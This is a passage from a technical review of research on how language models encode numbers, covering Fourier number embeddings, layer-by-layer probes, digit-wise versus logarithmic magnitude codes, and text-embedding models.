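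Fu and colleagues' models trained on swapped or isolated numbers could provide a finer comparison, because probes could recover some of the last digits from their vectors. If readable remainders cause the faster learning, these models should learn at a speed between the two extremes. Transplanting only the embedding tables into identical new networks would show whether the advantage lies in the number vectors or in the later layers.

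### Building the waves in by hand

Number vectors learned from text always combine several kinds of structure. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, avoided this problem by calculating the vectors from a formula. FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, replaces every number in a text with the same placeholder token. It then adds a code for the number's value to the placeholder's learned vector. The code has two entries for each digit:

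cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T), with T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on

For 42, the circle with period 10 gives an angle of 72 degrees, or the entries (0.31, 0.95). The circle with period 100 gives 151.2 degrees, or (−0.88, 0.48). Consecutive integers such as 42 and 43 are 36 degrees apart on the first circle but 3.6 degrees apart on the second. For decimal fractions, FoNE adds circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on. To produce an answer, the model outputs a pair of values for each digit, and the decoder picks the nearest of ten points spaced evenly around a circle.

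Zhou and colleagues trained models from random starting values with FoNE and with three alternatives. One used a separate token for each digit and another used Llama 3's tokens. The third, xVal, is an earlier method that multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value. The models gave these shares of correct answers:

| Number encoding | Addition with decimals | Subtraction | Multiplication |
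|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3 tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

FoNE also reached 99% accuracy on decimal addition with only 6,400 examples, a 64th of what models using digit or Llama 3 tokens needed. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that a FoNE model with 38 million parameters did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication than a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

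A network can therefore calculate very well from periodic number vectors that contain no text statistics, but this doesn't show that pretrained models calculate in the same way. FoNE's advantage also doesn't come only from the waves, since it fits each number into one token and uses a special decoder. For a closer comparison, Zhou and colleagues kept one token per number but listed its digits, so that 567 became (5, 6, 7). This reached 99.3% on addition with decimals after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six. The waves made learning much faster, but the model was almost as accurate without them. One weakness of the digit list is that normalization layers make 888888 and 999999 almost identical.

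With periods based on 5 instead of 10, accuracy on integer addition fell from 100% to 1.55%. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, have the same position on a circle with period 5, so the decoder can't distinguish them. If it had to guess between two equally likely candidates for each of six digits, it would get 1 answer in 64 right, or 1.56%. The result shows that the code has to distinguish all ten digits, but it doesn't show that language models need waves with period 10.

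Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested FoNE on harder problems, with up to 15 significant digits and several tasks at once. Models using it learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Addition is easier because a model only has to add angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 65. The model can do this on every circle separately, without carrying. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network must in effect recover the digits, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into angles.

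BitTokens, a proposed alternative code, stores a number as the 64 binary digits that computers normally use for decimal fractions, with one vector entry per digit. Small models trained with BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. In pretrained models, however, a probe based on binary digits had done worse than one based on sine waves. The way language models learn to store numbers from text is therefore not necessarily the best one for arithmetic.

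## Numbers in context: value and digit string in the hidden layers

Most of the evidence so far concerns input embeddings, which don't reflect context and exist only for single tokens. Later layers can use the surrounding words and combine the tokens of a longer number, such as 1998, which Llama 3 splits. Some researchers have found that hidden states encode a number's size, and others that they encode its digits.

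### Reading numbers layer by layer

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the wave pattern in number embeddings still appears when the numbers occur in ordinary text. They collected about 700,000 passages, including recipes, medical codes, dated legal documents and word problems. They trained probes at every layer of six models to read a number from the hidden state at its token. The test passages contained different numbers from the training passages, so a probe had to rely on a general pattern.

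Sinusoidal probes, which had worked well on input embeddings, were more than 80% accurate in all but two cases and more than 90% accurate in most. They were least accurate at the first and last layers, where the information about the number is spread over many features that also encode other information about the text. In the middle layers, a few sine waves encode the number.

A probe trained on one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model also worked well on most other layers, again except the first and last. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one, it was close to 100% accurate on the remaining layer if that layer was in the middle of the model. This held for all six models.

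Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the input embedding's contribution remains unless a later layer cancels it. Štefánik and colleagues found that this carry-over is the main reason the pattern persists. The probe is also scored only on the token's own value, so the right answer for "199" is 199 whether the text is about 199 grams of flour or the year 1998. High accuracy therefore shows that the token's identity survives in a regular form, but it does not show that the model represents the quantity the text refers to.

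Probes trained on natural text also worked on sums, but probes trained on sums did not work on natural text. Many studies of numbers in context use short artificial prompts, so their results may not hold for natural text either.

For longer numbers, Štefánik and colleagues inserted numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles and tried to read every token of the number from the hidden state at the last one. In the small Llama model, they recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, so for 427,615, the hidden state at "615" would also reveal "427". Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five positions back. The conclusion can depend on the choice of probe, since TunedLens, a general tool that translates hidden states into token predictions, recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, and only about half the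 time.

### Errors that are close in digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that a model adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 by mistake than 831 or 834. Mistakes close to the correct value would be expected if the model stored the sum as a slightly noisy quantity. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers differed from the correct one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. These errors are consistent with a model that represents numbers digit by digit, but forgotten carries could also explain them.

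The model's comparisons are harder to explain by the size of the numbers. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. A model that compared quantities should make the fewest errors on the hundreds, because those pairs are at least 100 apart.

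Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle with ten positions, so for 427 the three probes should give the positions of 4, 2 and 7. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other number bases rarely exceeded 20%, although base 5 did better. The Mistral result is less surprising because that model receives each digit as a separate token, whereas Llama 3 receives "427" as one token and has to learn from usage that it contains a 4, a 2 and a 7.

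A probe that represented the whole value on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence against a code for value, because the 2,000 positions on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on a digit circle.

The digit circles may also be another description of the waves that other researchers found. Any pattern in the tens digit repeats every hundred numbers, so it is a sum of waves with periods of 100, 50, 33.3 and so on. The wave with period 100 is not enough by itself, because it places 49 only 3.6 degrees from 50 but 32 degrees from 40, which has the same tens digit as 49. A hidden state that contains enough of these waves supports both digit probes and wave probes.

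To test whether the model uses the digits, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and edited the hidden state at the third layer. They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts 5. Moving the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model answer 325. The model gave the exact intended number 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the other two, and about half of its answers were close to it. A comparable edit along a straight line of values succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit directions clearly affect the answer. To explain why most edits missed the exact target, Levy and Geva suggest that other representations may exist alongside the digits, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere in the model before the third layer.

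### Similarity in value and in spelling

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The Levenshtein edit distance counts how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The numerical distance uses logarithms:

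d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

Apart from a tiny constant that the authors added to allow for zero, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. They turned each distance into a similarity by dividing it by the largest distance in the range and subtracting the result from 1. The two measures can disagree sharply:

| Pair | Edit distance | Similarity as strings | Numerical distance | Similarity as numbers |
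|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The number 200 is much closer to 199 than to 100 in value, but its digit string is more like that of 100. If a model gave both measures equal weight, 100 and 200 would have a similarity score of 0.58, and 199 and 200 would have a score of 0.50. The second pair would score higher only if value had more than about 57% of the weight.

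On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%, so edit distance added 12 percentage points. Marjieh and colleagues then labelled the numbers with programming terms, writing int(200) to mark a whole number or str(200) to mark a string of characters. Edit distance added 21 points with the str label and 8 with the int label. Context therefore changes how much each measure matters, but numerical distance still had an influence with the str label, as did edit distance with the int label.

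Similarity ratings have no right answer, since someone could reasonably call 100 and 200 similar. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also tested the models on practical choices that do have one. In one example, a chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million but has only 685 and 791. The closer value is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the option with the more similar digits in 37% of such problems, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so Llama's errors could reflect confusion about the task as much as a pull towards similar strings.

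The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B contain information about how similar two numbers are in value and as digit strings. Linear probes at one late layer predicted the numerical distance between two numbers with a correlation of 0.92 and the edit distance between their digit strings with a correlation of 0.65.

### Evidence for magnitude

In psychology, Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. A mental scale with logarithmic spacing would produce this. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tested whether hidden states have the same spacing. The study put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and measured the distances between their hidden states. At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences in logarithm explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while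 differences in value explained 14–32%.

The study's evidence against the digit account is that digit count explains only 8–15% of the variance, while the logarithm explains 55–63%. But digit count doesn't capture which digits a number contains. Since 420, 427 and 983 all have three digits, a code for individual digits could be strong and still contribute nothing to that 8–15%. Such a code would also be hard to detect with the numbers chosen, because of the 17 values from 10 upwards, only the number 15 doesn't end in 0.

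Frequency could also explain the logarithmic pattern, since smaller numbers are more common in text. As a control, the study matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. Distances between the nouns correlated with their meanings (0.41–0.66) but hardly with their frequencies (0.04–0.17). Frequency alone is therefore unlikely to produce the pattern. The control doesn't rule out that the contexts in which numbers appear arrange them by size through co-occurrence.

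A causal test used comparisons between numbers in mixed formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The study shifted the hidden states along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of a number's size. At the fifth layer of Llama 3 8B, this changed the probability of the answer 4.1 times as much as random shifts did. At layer 23, where the distances fitted a logarithmic scale best, the ratio was only 1.2. Even the fifth-layer effect was only 2.8 percentage points, and the direction itself is uncertain because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 values perfectly in many ways.

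A number's size is also easy to confuse with its length. Each tenfold increase adds one digit, so over a wide range a number's logarithm is nearly the same as its length. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models copying prompts such as "17=17, 1004=1004, 98=98, 112=" and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. In five of six models, the first principal component put the numbers in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.41. They repeated the test with random strings of letters, ranked as if they were numbers in base 26, so that longer strings counted as larger. Pythia and Mistral still reached 0.89, although the letters had no numerical meaning.

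The apparent spacing also depended on the method. With PCA, it was close to logarithmic or more compressed. With partial least squares, which finds directions that match the true values, it was wider in most models.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number. On artificial comparison questions, the best probe for Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. On scientific papers from arXiv, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Even within the artificial questions, a probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of only 0.34 on decimals. The paper suggests that numbers in scientific text have many roles, and that the model may represent their sizes along a different direction for each role.

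*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports similar results on ordinary web text. Its probes predicted a number's order of magnitude with an R² of 0.54 and 0.55 in two Gemma 2 models and 0.69 in Qwen3-4B. The first principal component explained only 40–62% of the variance between orders of magnitude, and they didn't fall in a clear sequence along it.

These scores look poor next to the accuracy above 90% that Štefánik and colleagues reported for natural text, but the tasks differ. Their main test was to identify which of 1,000 single tokens a hidden state belonged to. The magnitude probes had to place numbers of any length on one line, and a model can compute the size of a long number only after combining several tokens.

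### A jump where the digit count changes

People find two colours easier to tell apart when they have different names, an effect that psychologists call categorical perception. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* looked for a similar effect between numbers with different digit counts. It compared a purely logarithmic distance with one that adds a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary:

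d(x, y) = |log x − log y| + 1, if x and y have different numbers of digits

On the logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 10 is 0.105 and the step from 10 to 11 is 0.095, so they are almost equal. Adding the extra amount of 1 increases the first step to 1.105.

The study tested six models on the numbers from 4 to 20. At every middle-to-late layer chosen for the main test, logarithmic distance fitted better with an extra amount added for crossing the boundary between 9 and 10. In the hidden states, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps. No comparable jump appeared at 15, the control. Crossing the boundary explained between 5% and 27% of the variation in distance beyond what the logarithm explained.

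The jump at 100 improved the fit 3.9 to 12.7 times as much as the jump at 10. Part of this difference may come from the range of numbers. The test at 100 used numbers from 70 to 130, which are so close together on a logarithmic scale that the plain version already fitted poorly. But a narrow range alone doesn't produce the jump, since a control at 150 showed only a negligible effect with numbers from 130 to 170, an even narrower range on that scale.

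Tokenization can't fully explain the jumps. Gemma and Qwen split 10 into two tokens, but Llama 3 has single tokens for 9, 10, 99 and 100 and still shows both jumps, with the largest increase from the first jump to the second. The study concludes that a change in the number of characters is enough, but Llama 3 has no direct access to the characters inside a token. It must have learned from usage that 99 and 100 differ in a way that 98 and 99 don't, possibly because people use two-digit numbers for ages, percentages and scores, which rarely go above 100.

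### Holding a number while writing it

Gemma 4 12B writes 52 as two tokens, "5" and then "2". When it is about to write the 5, its hidden state has to favour that digit and may also need to keep the 2 for the next step. *Beyond the Readout* separated these two functions in late-layer hidden states. Of the 22 directions that carry the answer to a calculation, nine align with the differences between the output vectors of the ten digits, and therefore determine which digit comes next. The other thirteen have no direct effect on the digits' scores.

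The paper then combined the nine output directions from one calculation, whose answer was, for example, 52, with the thirteen hidden directions from another, whose answer was 57. The first digit remained a 5. After that 5, the model's most likely next digit was the one from the second calculation, here 7, in 77.6% of cases. The model had therefore computed the second digit before writing the first.

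*Beyond the Readout* interprets the thirteen directions as an abstract representation of the whole number. To support this, it compared addition and subtraction, presented either as text or as images. It aligned the directions from two of these conditions, then tried to match numbers not used in the alignment from one condition to the same numbers in the other, choosing from 20 candidates each time. The match was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random sets of thirteen directions and 5% expected from guessing. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, gave similar results.

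This is good evidence that the representation doesn't depend much on how the calculation was presented. It is weaker evidence that the model represents a quantity rather than a set of digits, because separate codes for tens and units would also form a regular arrangement that one could align. Another result fits the digit explanation better. When the two calculations had the answers 52 and 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of cases, combining the tens digit of 52 with the units digit of 67. In this test, the hidden directions mainly stored the next digit. All the numbers were below 100, so the experiment doesn't show how the model stores longer answers.

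### Where the accounts agree and conflict

As in the helix, a hidden state can represent size along some directions and digits along others, so distance measures may detect one and probes the other. The two kinds of information also suit different tasks. A probe that estimates the size of 427 with an error of 2.3% could give any value from 417 to 437. That is precise enough to tell that 427 is less than 600, but not to copy it or add it exactly.

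*The Representational Geometry of Number* compared the hidden states of the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, arithmetic, order and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, most pairs of tasks used largely different directions, but linear maps between them gave correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. A model may therefore have much the same number line along different directions for different tasks, although nine numbers are a small sample. This would help explain why one linear probe works well for a fixed prompt but poorly for a collection of scientific papers.

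The same paper found an angle of 88.8 degrees between the direction for size and the direction that separates odd from even numbers. This is weak evidence for separate codes, because the choice of numbers almost guarantees it. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so the direction that separates the two groups reflects almost no difference in size. Prime numbers in this range are smaller on average than composite ones, and the angle between the size direction and the direction that separates primes from composites was only 68.8 degrees.

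The accounts conflict more directly over how models compare numbers. In the Weber's law study, Llama 3 8B was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity was 5% greater than the smaller and 89% of the time when it was three times the smaller, as expected if the model compared sizes. Levy and Geva found no such advantage for larger differences. The model may compare digits when both numbers are written in digits, and use approximate size when one is written as a phrase such as "three dozen". The Weber's law study also tested plain digits, but Llama 3 8B got 99.9% of those comparisons right, leaving too few errors to show which method it used.

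The studies also disagree about which code matters more. The Weber's law study treats digit structure as secondary because it explains less of the variance in distance. But its causal test had the smallest effect where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, and the study of digit-count boundaries found a similar mismatch between early and late layers. A pattern's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* fine-tuned seven models to compare numbers in different notations, with and without an additional training goal that made the comparison easier to read from the hidden states. The additional goal raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8% and improved six of the seven models. This suggests that a clearer internal comparison improves the answers, though the goal also gave the models an extra training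 signal about which number was larger.

### Text-embedding models

Text-embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector, usually so that a search engine can find related passages. They build this vector from hidden states, so it may also preserve information about numbers.

In *Evaluating Embedding Generalization*, Kabane (2025) gave 14 such models 24 lists of 50 numbers each. The lists belonged to six families: consecutive integers, even numbers, odd numbers, primes, composites and the Recamán sequence, which jumps back and forth according to a fixed rule. The best silhouette score for these families was 0.31, from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 Embedding model, which is below the 0.5 that Kabane gives as the usual threshold for good clustering. Four small models had negative scores.

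The low scores understate how well the best models separated the families. For four of these models, the k-means clusters had the same silhouette score as the true families, which strongly suggests that k-means recovered the families exactly. But even numbers all end in even digits, and nearly all primes end in odd ones, so a model could group many of the lists by their digits without representing any number theory.

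Davies and colleagues obtained their close linear fits from single numbers in embedding models by OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. For positive decimals, however, the first principal component explained at most about 40% of the variance. When the integers included negative values, this component mainly separated positive from negative numbers, and size appeared only in later components. They regard the remaining variation as noise that obscures a continuous scale, but some of it may be information about the digits, which a test for a single number line would count as noise.
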